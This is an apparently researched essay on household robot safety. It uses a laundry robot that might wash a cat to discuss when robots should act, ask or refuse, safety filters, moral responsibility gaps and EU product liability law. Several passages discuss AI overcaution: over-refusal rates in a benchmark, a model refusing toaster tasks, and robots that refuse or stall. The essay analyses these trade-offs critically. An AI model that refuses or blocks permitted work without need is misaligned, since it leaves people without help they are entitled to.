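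Too many questions would make the robot a nuisance. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that treats an interruption as most disruptive just after it has asked something, and steadily less so after that. This works well for questions about what a person wants. But if the robot suspects there is a cat in the laundry, it should ask even if it has just asked about socks, because the possible harm far outweighs the disruption.

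### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, combines the three options in one decision. A language model's answers are used to estimate the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost according to this table:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
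| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19, refuses when the chance is above 60%, and asks in between. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100,000 lowers the first threshold to about 1 in 100,000. The robot would then ask before starting a load of laundry with a 1 in 9,450 chance of containing a cat, but would start without asking if the chance were 1 in 449,000.

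In tests with three small models, the system executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average cost per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. However, the models received a written description of each scene. If a robot's perception system describes a cat as laundry, "load the washing machine" looks like a clear request, and the robot will carry it out. The probability that an instruction is unsafe therefore has to account for the chance that the description is wrong.

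Refusing is the safest option when the robot hasn't started and can't find out what it needs to know. In one set of real-robot trials by Sun and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra refused half of the dangerous toaster tasks because it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". That is a good reason to refuse if nobody is around to check, but if the robot can look at the plug or ask the owner, it should try that first. If the robot has already started, refusing to continue may not be enough, because a robot that has lifted a cat, for example, still has to put it down.

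### Fixed work areas and pet tags

Designers can make some of these decisions easier by restricting the robot. A laundry robot could work only in the laundry room, and a kitchen robot could cut only what someone has placed in a special box. The makers would then have fewer situations to test, and a robot that never leaves the laundry room can't knock anyone down the stairs. But a cat could still get in and fall asleep there, so the room would need a door that stays shut while the robot works, and the robot would have to check for animals already inside. A household might also need several such robots to replace one that can go anywhere.

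A radio tag on the cat's collar could let the robot locate the cat without having to distinguish fur from wool. A towel wouldn't block the signal, so the tag would be a far more independent check than a second picture. But the battery can run out, a steel drum can weaken the signal, and a neighbour's cat may have no tag. If the robot receives no signal, it should treat the cat's position as unknown. A collar that has come off is worse, because the robot could receive a signal from behind the sofa while the cat was asleep in the laundry. Tags are therefore most useful alongside a camera, and the robot should stop if either indicates a cat.

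### Filters that block unsafe movements

A safety filter is software that checks a robot's movements before the motors carry them out. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the usual method. At each time step, the filter replaces any unsafe movement the model proposes with the closest one that keeps the robot within a defined set of safe states. This works even if the model was never trained to avoid unsafe movements.

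The filter can prevent only the harms that its definition of safety covers. Traditional definitions rule out physical states such as collisions and excessive force. A filter that limited only speed and force would let a robot lower a cat gently into the drum. Sinha and colleagues give other examples that these definitions miss, such as leaving a blanket on a space heater or handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and consider it infeasible to list every such case.

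Some filters use a vision-language model to identify objects to avoid. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), this is too slow to repeat while the robot moves, so the filter can do it only at the start and can't track anything that moves later. The paper instead proposes using the VLA's internal signals to identify which object it is about to approach, and treating everything else as an obstacle. This is fast enough to track moving objects, but if the VLA mistook a cat for its target, such as a sweater, the filter would not protect the cat.

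Filters can also make a robot worse at its job. A correction may put the robot in a position unlike any in its training, where its next movements are less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* proposes more varied demonstrations as a remedy. In tests reported in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a real robot arm without a filter always spilled a bag's contents. Existing filters reduced the failures, but the robot stalled more often. A new filter did better on both counts from some starting positions, but it sometimes pushed the robot outside its training and lowered its success rate while preventing failures.

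### CORE

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORE uses camera images to infer the safety rules a filter should enforce. A vision-language model generates simple rules from the images, for example that the area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the area on a map of 20-centimetre squares. CORE counts the safe and unsafe observations of each square, and the robot treats the square as safe if at least half of them are safe. The filter then picks the movement closest to the planned one that keeps the robot on safe squares.

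The team ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot in a laboratory. The planned route was safe in 15 trials and led into a danger, such as an area closed off by cones, in the other 15. CORE succeeded in 13 trials of each kind. A filter that only avoided obstacles let the robot finish every safe route but never stopped it from taking a dangerous one. One of CORE's four failures came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route, and the other three came from errors in identifying or locating hazards.

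CORE would need to be much more reliable to protect a cat. The team calculated that at least 90% of routes would be safe if its estimates of CORE's detection rates were right, but the laundry robot's risk had already fallen to 1 in 9,450 after one look. In a separate test, the vision-language model took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, long enough for a cat to cross a room. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that, as in the towel problem, a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next.

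CORE's filter can always find an acceptable action because it allows the robot to stand still. But stopping may be dangerous if the robot is holding something.

### Open-world safety

Tsai and colleagues propose a broader goal called open-world safety. A household robot should keep meeting its specified safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't complete its task. This requires that the right protection is in force for the current scene and its history, and that the robot still has a safe way to respond. The first condition fails if the robot clears a heap of laundry while a cat is under one of the towels, and the second fails if it identifies the cat only after the washing machine has locked its door and filled with water.

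Tsai and colleagues' thought experiment about the paint cloth concerns the first condition. The robot was interrupted while rinsing a dark cloth and must now wipe a light-coloured chair. They argue that the robot should remain banned from using that cloth until it has evidence that the same cloth is clean. It can finish washing the cloth and check it, or take another that it knows to be clean. They suggest testing this with washable paint and white fabric, in three cases where the final scene looks the same but the cleaning was verified, interrupted or only recorded as complete. A robot that behaved the same way in all three cases would be ignoring the cloth's history.

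Evidence about the drum can also go out of date, so the robot should check the drum immediately before closing the door, even if it checked a minute earlier.

Tsai and colleagues want robots to treat an unresolved fact as unknown, never as safe. Applied to every unknown fact about a home, this rule could stop a robot from acting at all, so they have it seek more evidence only when the answer could change which action is safe. For example, the robot should check whether a lump under a towel is breathing, because it could be the cat, but it doesn't need to find out whether a sock is black or navy.

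Their thought experiment about a full container concerns the second condition. A robot carries a container along the same route twice, and both times a person steps into its path. The first time, the container is empty and the robot's normal stop is safe, but the second time it is full and the same stop splashes the person. A gentler stop would prevent both the collision and the spill, but only if the robot started it earlier. The robot therefore has to recognise, before anyone steps in front of it, that its load has reduced its options.

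*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) measured this trade-off in the water experiment mentioned earlier. A robot arm carried a cylindrical container 8 centimetres wide, filled to a depth of 10 centimetres, and made an emergency stop from close to its top speed. Ordinary smooth braking stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, with a tilt of 22.3 degrees and a spill. The paper's own method took 0.87 seconds, with a tilt of 5.3 degrees. It modelled the water as a pendulum and repeatedly calculated the fastest stop that would keep the tilt within about 5 degrees.

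The arm was moving at about half a metre per second, so if it slowed at a steady rate, the gentler stop would need only about 3 centimetres more. But the robot has to know what it is carrying. When the team made the pendulum in the model 50% too long, the tilt rose to 8.1 degrees. Hynninen and Kyrki also assume that the arm can move in any direction as it stops, which may not be true beside a washing machine. Nobody has an equally simple model of a cat in a bundle of clothes, so the robot would have to move slowly enough throughout to be able to lower the bundle to the floor and open its gripper at any time.

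Open-world safety is so far a goal and a research plan. Tsai and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they assume that the robot has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. Their approach protects only what someone has specified, so a robot whose designers forgot about animals could meet every requirement and still harm a cat.

### Does caution make a robot useless?

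A robot that keeps checking, asking and refusing could be too slow or cautious for anyone to want. Derner observes that refusing clear requests makes a robot useless, and cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

The evidence suggests that a robot can be cautious about dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 language models on both kinds of request. On average, they wrongly refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and the models that carried out fewer dangerous instructions did not refuse significantly more harmless ones. However, there was a strong trade-off among the seven Claude models and among the seven Gemini models. Differences in quality between developers may hide a trade-off that each developer faces. An error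 rate of 11.9% would also be irritating at home, since a household that made five harmless requests a day would get about four wrong refusals a week.

Training can reduce the trade-off between refusing dangerous tasks and completing safe ones. When Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of refusal to a robot arm's training, the arm completed almost no dangerous tasks and did no worse on safe ones.

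The objection also treats every unfinished task as the same kind of failure. Tsai and colleagues distinguish safe non-completion, in which the robot leaves a task unfinished in a stable state that harms nobody, from unsafe failure and unnecessary refusal. The laundry example could end in any of these ways:

| | Cat unharmed | Cat harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes washed | Success | Harm that a count of finished loads would record as success |
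| Clothes not washed | Safe non-completion, or unnecessary refusal if there was no reason to stop | Unsafe failure, such as halting with the cat shut in the drum |

Designers need to measure both the laundry loads a robot finishes and the harm it does, and to record why it left any load unfinished. If they score only finished loads, the robot gets more credit for washing a cat with the clothes than for stopping to let the cat out. They can't score harm alone either, because a robot that never moves would get a perfect result.

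In the invented laundry example, caution causes little inconvenience. For a household that runs five loads a week, looking twice at each load takes ten minutes of the robot's time. If the errors are independent, about one load in ten would set off a false alarm, or roughly one every two weeks. The robot could then leave the suspicious part of the heap and wash the rest, so a false alarm would leave the owner with a few unwashed sweaters on the floor.

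## Who is responsible when a robot causes harm

Even cautious household robots will eventually hurt some pets. If a robot harms a family's cat by washing it, the family will want to know who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that "responsible" has several meanings, which overlap with causation, blame, accountability and liability. Much of the disagreement about robots comes from confusing these meanings.

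### Four senses of responsibility

People are causally responsible for a harm if something they did contributed to it, even if they did nothing wrong. An owner who told the robot to load the washing machine helped cause the cat's death, because the robot would otherwise have left the heap alone.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) limit blame to wrongdoing that the person intended, knew about or could control, and for which they have no justification or excuse.

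A person is answerable for an action if others can reasonably ask them to justify it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes justifying an action from describing its causes, which an eyewitness could do. For example, an engineer who explains why the team released the robot without a weight sensor is offering a justification, while explaining how its image encoder works only describes a cause.

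Finally, someone may have a moral duty to compensate the victim, whatever the law requires. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls this moral liability for damages. It doesn't always depend on blame. If you slip on ice and fall through a neighbour's window, you may owe them a new one even though you did nothing wrong.

The table shows how these senses apply to the laundry accident. The supplier is the company that trained the general model that the maker used to build its robot.

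| | Helped cause the harm | To blame | Answerable | Owes repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes, by giving the instruction | If they ignored a clear warning to check for the cat | Yes, to the rest of the household | Perhaps, if the cat was a neighbour's |
| Maker | Yes, by building and selling the robot | If it skipped reasonable tests or precautions, or hid the risk | Yes | Plausibly even without blame, because it profits from the risk |
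| Supplier | Yes, if its model mislabelled the cat | If it hid a known weakness or recommended the model for unsuitable work | Yes, at least to the maker | Depends on what it promised |
| Robot | Yes | No, on most views | No, on most views | No, because it owns nothing |

Researchers disagree about whether a robot itself can be responsible. *Instrumental Robots* reports that most authors in this debate think current AI systems can't be morally responsible because they aren't moral agents. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the opposite view. *Responsible domestic robotics* (Urquhart, Reedman-Flint and Leesakul, 2019) cites a set of British principles for robotics that includes the statement "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents."

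This dispute matters less to the family than it might seem. Kiener adopts the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that holding one more party responsible doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. If the robot were to blame, a maker that had skipped its tests would be no less to blame. The "robot responsibility" that Hutler and colleagues describe doesn't take blame away from people either, since it refers only to the harms a robot should be designed to avoid.

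### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create such cases. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
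2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. So nobody is to blame for the harm it does.

He begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects that.

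Matthias thinks this division fails when a machine learns. Programmers train a neural network on examples but can't directly inspect what it has learned, so they can only test what it does. If the machine also learns while in use, the test results go out of date. Such a machine has to try actions that may turn out badly, so some mistakes are part of how it works and can't be removed as defects.

In one example, Matthias imagines a family home with an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robotic dog. The robot learns that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody. He concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or deal with harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

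### A foreseeable kind of accident

The first premise is too strong if it requires a person to foresee the particular accident. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking can't foresee whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but is plainly to blame if a brick kills a passer-by. It is enough that they could foresee that kind of harm.

Similarly, the maker of a laundry robot can't predict which cat its robot will mistake for a sweater, or when. But in the earlier invented example, the maker could predict that its robots would miss about 2,600 cats a year.

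Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors, so it doesn't help to assign responsibility. He is right that there is no guarantee, but people can be blamed for taking a risk even if they didn't know what would happen.

Another of Matthias's examples counts against the footnote. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says that the programmer did the best anyone could, and so isn't responsible for the false alarms if the program's limitations are known in advance. That defence works only if the programmer could choose the balance between the two kinds of error. A programmer who chose to miss more cancers to avoid annoying healthy patients would then be open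 to blame. The maker of a laundry robot makes the same choice when it sets the threshold at which the robot reports a cat.

The second premise has a similar weakness. The maker controls much of the risk, even though nobody controls each grasp. It decides whether the robot weighs each bundle, whether it looks twice, and whether it is allowed to start the wash by itself. If the second look's errors were independent of the first's, it would catch nearly all the animals the first look missed. The maker also decides whether the robot keeps learning after it is sold. If the software that detects animals doesn't change, the factory tests still apply to it.

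Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines is also less convincing for robots that do laundry. His examples are planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. No company has to sell a laundry robot, so a company that releases one too early can't justify the decision by saying it was necessary.

His argument is more persuasive when the kind of error is new. Suppose a certain striped fabric made a detector ignore everything within 20 centimetres of it, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. The maker could foresee that its robot would have some unknown flaw, but that is true of almost any product and too vague to act on. His argument is weaker when the robot fails to detect a small, half-covered cat in an unexpected place, because engineers already know that such objects are hard to detect.

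A maker's blame for a harm depends on whether it did enough to prevent it, given what it knew. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, but that alone doesn't make them to blame for the deaths.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees with both pessimists, who want to restrict or stop AI because of the gap, and optimists, who want to bridge it.

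One way to support this view is to look at what people do when they hold someone responsible. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* gives the example of a person harmed by a friend's carelessness, who can express their upset to get the friend to recognise the harm, apologise and behave differently in future. A family whose cat has died can treat the robot's maker in much the same way. Even though the robot runs on a neural network, they can ask why it didn't weigh the bundle, reject a feeble answer and demand a change to every robot of that model.

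However, the maker might be able to show the family that it took every reasonable precaution. The family would then still have nobody to blame, which is what worried Matthias.

Königs doesn't rule out responsibility gaps, but he argues that they can arise only where everyone involved took due care. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle, knows that she can't predict what it will do, and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks. It injures some bystanders. She is obviously to blame, although she had no control over the vehicle at the time. The machine's autonomy therefore doesn't excuse negligence, recklessness or malice.

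He then challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous. A careful robot maker's conduct isn't clearly an example, since a careful maker of ordinary machines can also be blameless. If a cat climbs into an ordinary washing machine and the careful manufacturer isn't to blame, nobody calls that a responsibility gap.

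The best candidate for a harm that is nobody's fault because a robot caused it may be an error that would be careless if a person made it. Someone who put a fully visible cat in the drum while doing the laundry would be careless and to blame. Kelly and colleagues found that the best models sometimes fail at visual tasks that people find easy, so a robot might make the same mistake even though its designers had been careful, and then nobody would be to blame.

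Königs objects that one such definition, by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, depends on which person we imagine in the robot's place. Someone with normal eyesight would be to blame, but someone who saw as badly as the robot might not be. This objection can be taken further, because a person who knew their sight was that poor would be careless not to feel through the clothes for a cat. The maker knows, or should know, how poorly its robot sees, so it should have made the robot check in some other way. This closes most of the apparent gap, leaving mainly the kinds of error that nobody could have been expected to discover.

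### Whether a gap would matter

Suppose some gaps remain. A common worry is that people who can't be blamed have less reason to be careful. Königs replies that careless people can still be blamed, made to pay and punished, because gaps arise only when everyone was careful. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they caused even when they aren't to blame. (The law sometimes does this through strict liability, which requires no fault.)

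Königs also answers Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, which is that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin. Königs thinks there are other ways to show respect, and that the most powerful is to do everything possible to avoid killing people, even if this means using autonomous machines. The same reasoning would apply to pets. Nobody yet knows whether robots would put fewer cats in washing machines than people do, but if they did, it would be odd to refuse to use them only so that there was always a person to blame.

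Königs's reply about incentives works only if people can tell what counts as due care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is still unsettled whether similar standards can be set for AI, whose behaviour may depend on a manufacturer, several programmers and the user.

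They also object to letting engineers set the standard alone. Experts may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect, while the public reasonably disagrees. For example, an engineer might be proud of a detector that missed only 2% of cats, while cat owners might think it should never have gone on sale. In medical negligence cases, courts used to rely on doctors' opinions of what was acceptable, but they have been moving away from this because a profession's view can be biased or too conservative. Until someone settles the standard, a maker can call almost any robot carefully designed, and the claim will be hard to disprove.

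### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that even machines that don't learn can produce them. Household robots can illustrate all four.

A gap in culpability can arise simply because many people were involved. Suppose the supplier's model often fails to recognize grey fur, the maker chose a camera that performs poorly in low light, a technician installed the robot in a windowless room, and the owner left clothes on the floor. Each may have a fair excuse, since nobody could have predicted what the combination would do.

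A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their part in what happened. The robot maker's engineers may not know why a supplier's model labelled a cat as a sweater, and the supplier may refuse to discuss its training data because the data is a trade secret. The gap can arise even when somebody is clearly to blame.

Public accountability concerns public bodies, so it matters less in a private home. But if a town council lent robots to elderly residents and a robot injured someone, the council would owe the public an explanation. It might be unable to give one if the private company that built the system wouldn't say how it worked.

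The last gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility, concerns what people do before an accident. Some engineers don't realise that a duty applies to them. For example, a team might design a household robot without thinking about animals. Others know about the duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, perhaps because their managers want the robot in shops by Christmas.

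This division helps show why a single remedy won't be enough. Software that explained the robot's labels might help the engineers account for the accident, but it wouldn't make anyone think about cats beforehand. A compensation fund would help the family pay a vet, but they still wouldn't know why the robot had acted as it did.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system, including the people in it, so that every relevant action can be traced to at least one person. That person must understand what the machine can and can't do, and must know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour. A manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, can then be blamed for that decision even though the manager wasn't driving. A robot maker could apply this by having a senior manager approve each release after seeing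 the measured rate at which the robot fails to detect animals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci admit that blaming developers in this way is more controversial, since they have less say over what the company releases.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, the "epistemic responsibility gap" and "control misalignment". The epistemic gap concerns, roughly, not knowing whom to blame, and it fits many household accidents. If the supplier blames the maker's camera and the maker blames the supplier's model, one of them may well have been careless, but the family can't tell which. Records of what the robot sensed and did might settle that, though they couldn't identify a culprit if everyone had been careful.

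### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that AI accidents leave too many people responsible, rather than too few, if "responsible" means answerable. For a person to be answerable for a harm, he says, it is enough that they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling for him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he had taken care. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on still applies. If you promised to take your children to the beach and couldn't, you should do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising.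 For the driver, the next best thing includes giving the parents an answer.

The condition covers many people when a machine causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so the engineer and the owner both contributed and must answer for it. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but doesn't remove it.

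It isn't practical to question everyone who worked on a robot, but it would be arbitrary to pick out one or two of them. Kiener suggests that somebody could volunteer to answer for the harm. He had already asked in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* whether people can take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by declaring that they do. If the volunteer was already answerable, the declaration only gives others permission to single that person out, which would answer the objection that responsibility can't be created out of nothing. A robot maker could make such a declaration in advance by promising to answer for every animal its robots injure, whoever supplied the parts.

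Kiener expects the objection that people want someone to blame, and that being answerable is a poor substitute. He replies that blame is still appropriate if the answers reveal a fault, and that if they don't, it is unclear why anyone would still need it. This reply works well for the family, who would get an explanation and an assurance that the maker took the death seriously, but less well for the cat. Kiener bases the duty to answer partly on respect for victims as people who can make claims of their own, and a cat can't demand an explanation. If the robot had killed a stray, the harm to the animal would have been the same, but there might be nobody with the standing to ask for an explanation.

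### The Partnership Principle

These arguments mostly concern what happens after an accident, but Hutler and colleagues propose a rule for people deciding whether to give a task to a robot. Their Partnership Principle forbids people to use an autonomous robot for a task unless they know or reasonably believe that it won't violate their own moral, ethical or legal obligations while doing it. For example, someone with a duty not to put a cat in the washing machine may, under this principle, leave the laundry to a robot only if they know or reasonably believe that the robot won't put a cat in the machine.

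Hutler and colleagues first argue, on practical grounds, that people and robots will run into trouble if they follow different moral rules, because neither will know what the other will do. In a famous example from Immanuel Kant, a murderer comes to the door looking for the owner of the house. A servant lies and says that the owner is out, but the owner has heard the murderer and slipped out of the back door, where the murderer catches him. The servant and the owner both wanted the owner to survive, but neither knew what the other would do. Similarly, a cat's owner might shut it in the laundry room to keep it away from the robot vacuum cleaner, mistakenly assuming that the laundry robot checks for animals as a person would.

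The second argument is moral, and holds that people shouldn't escape a duty by giving the job to someone or something that doesn't recognise the duty. For example, a man who hates his neighbour's cat would still be to blame if he bought a robot that ignores animals and left the laundry-room window open so the cat could get in, and the robot then hurt it.

Hutler and colleagues accept that the principle may not apply to trivial effects, such as a bump on the toe from a robot vacuum cleaner. But if your self-driving car runs over a guest's foot, you can't excuse yourself by saying the car follows different ethical principles from yours. Their exception covers robots that can't do significant harm to "persons or their property". Taken literally, this would exempt a robot that could harm only stray cats and hedgehogs, so the exception needs to mention animals too.

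### What an ordinary buyer can know

The obvious objection is that buyers cannot judge a robot's perception. Urquhart and colleagues note that the international definition of a personal service robot describes its users as usually lay people. Hutler and colleagues acknowledge that the demand on self-driving car owners "may set a very high bar".

Their principle also covers both a robot's rules and its perception. A buyer might reasonably believe that a robot follows the right rule, such as never harming an animal, without knowing whether it can recognise an animal under a towel. Both of their arguments are mainly about robots that follow the wrong rules, but a robot with excellent rules and poor perception could still put the cat in the wash, which the owner has a duty to prevent.

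An owner can't learn much about a robot's perception from using it, and after a year without an accident could easily mistake a dangerous robot for a safe one. In the invented example, one load in 200 contains a cat. If the robot missed a fifth of those cats, a household that ran five loads a week would still have a 77% chance of getting through the first year without an accident. If it missed only 2%, the chance would be 97%.

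A buyer can reasonably believe a robot is safe without testing it personally, just as people reasonably trust lifts and medicines because they have grounds to think somebody competent has assessed them. To give buyers such grounds, the maker would have to publish how often its robot misses animals, under what conditions, and preferably who checked. If the maker published false figures, it would be to blame, and a buyer who relied on them would have done nothing wrong. If it published nothing, an owner with a cat would have little basis for letting the robot do laundry unsupervised.

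A warning in the manual can make the owner partly responsible, as with Matthias's candle, but only if the owner can act on it. "Check the drum for pets before each wash" is a fair instruction for a robot that waits for permission to start, but much less fair for one that the company advertises as doing the laundry while everyone is at work.

The owner can also meet the principle by handing over less of the task. Matthias observes that a machine would be pointless if an expert had to check all its work, since the expert could do the work instead. This is a serious problem for a program that diagnoses cancer in places without doctors, but a small one for a robot that does laundry. An owner who lets the robot load the machine and checks the drum before pressing start still avoids most of the work.

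## Liability and safety law for household robots

If a household robot injures a child or kills a cat in the European Union, the family can claim compensation without showing that anyone was morally to blame. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which replaces a 1985 law, can make a manufacturer liable even if it was careful. Separate rules govern how safe a robot must be before a company may sell it, but some may not apply to robots that do housework.

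### The Product Liability Directive

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and how any ability to learn after its sale affects it. A recital, part of the law's introductory explanation of its purpose, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A manufacturer therefore can't use Matthias's argument about learning machines to avoid liability.

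Article 4 counts software as a product. The robot's maker is liable for defective components, so the family can sue it even if the error came from a supplier's vision model. The family can also sue the supplier if its model was defective and made the robot defective. When both companies are liable, each owes the family the full amount, and they can settle between themselves who bears the cost. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot is still liable for the robot.

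A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect came from a software update, or the lack of one needed for safety, while the software was under the manufacturer's control.

The family's main difficulty is that the maker has most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made the claim plausible can have the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must take trade secrets into account. Under Article 10, it must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

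| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
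| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the recitals, a claimant relying on the last one doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

The Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".) An individual robot is placed on the market when its maker or importer first supplies it, so the old law applies to a robot that reached a shop in November 2026, even if a family buys it in January.

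Each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law, and many are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A family suing a private company generally can't rely directly on a directive, so until their country acts, they depend on its existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

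### An injured child

Suppose a two-year-old reaches into the drum as the robot closes the door, and the door breaks two of the child's fingers. The Directive covers personal injury, so the parents can claim on the child's behalf.

The Directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court would have to decide what safety people are entitled to expect. They can probably expect a robot sold for family homes not to shut a door on a toddler, even if the maker argues that it detects hands 99.9% of the time and that the injury was bad luck. The recitals support this by including children's foreseeable behaviour in a product's expected use. A warning to keep children away wouldn't be enough to make an unsafe robot safe.

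The parents could argue that an obvious malfunction caused the accident. If the court disagreed, perhaps because the robot had done what its software was designed to do, they could ask for the maker's test results. They could also rely on the presumption for technically complex cases, but they would still have to show that a defect was likely.

The maker's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This might work for a flaw like the striped-fabric one, but not for the known difficulty of detecting small, half-hidden objects. Article 18 lets countries withdraw this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products, so the same accident could lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

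A successful claim covers medical costs and other financial losses, such as lower future earnings. The child can also recover for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Under Article 13, a court can reduce the award if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was at fault. A two-year-old isn't responsible for their parents, so on this wording the parents' inattention shouldn't reduce the child's compensation. National law may, however, let the maker recover part of the money from the parents.

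### A dead cat

Article 6 covers injury to people, damage to property and loss of data, but it doesn't mention animals. A cat's owner can therefore recover its value only if the cat counts as property. National laws generally treat animals as property, even where their wording suggests otherwise. Section 90a of Germany's Civil Code states that animals are not things, but it applies the rules about things to them unless another provision sets a different rule. France's Civil Code recognises animals as sentient living beings but subjects them to the law of property, apart from the laws that protect them.

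Under the 1985 law, owners couldn't recover the first 500 euros of damage to property, which would have ruled out a claim for most cats. The new Directive covers property damage of any amount, as the law firm Covington (2025) notes. But an adult cat from a shelter may have almost no market value, so its owner could still receive very little.

Treating a cat injured by a robot may cost much more than the cat's market value. Under Germany's Civil Code, treatment costs aren't disproportionate merely because they considerably exceed the animal's value. The robot's maker might therefore have to pay thousands of euros to treat an injured cat, but almost nothing if the robot had killed it.

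Whether an owner can recover damages for grief depends on the country. Spain's Civil Code entitles a companion animal's owner, and others who live with it, to compensation for moral damage if an injury kills the animal or seriously harms its health. Reed Smith listed Spain among the five countries with no known progress on the Directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused a dog owner damages in 2012 for the shock of the animal's death. An owner who became ill could instead try to claim for personal injury, which under the Directive includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a court might find the connection to the defect too indirect.

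The rules of proof are the same as for the child, but the rule about fault works differently because the owner is the injured person. The court could reduce the award if the owner had ignored a fair instruction to check the drum. The law compensates the owner for lost property, not for the harm to the cat itself, so there would be no claim if the robot killed a stray.

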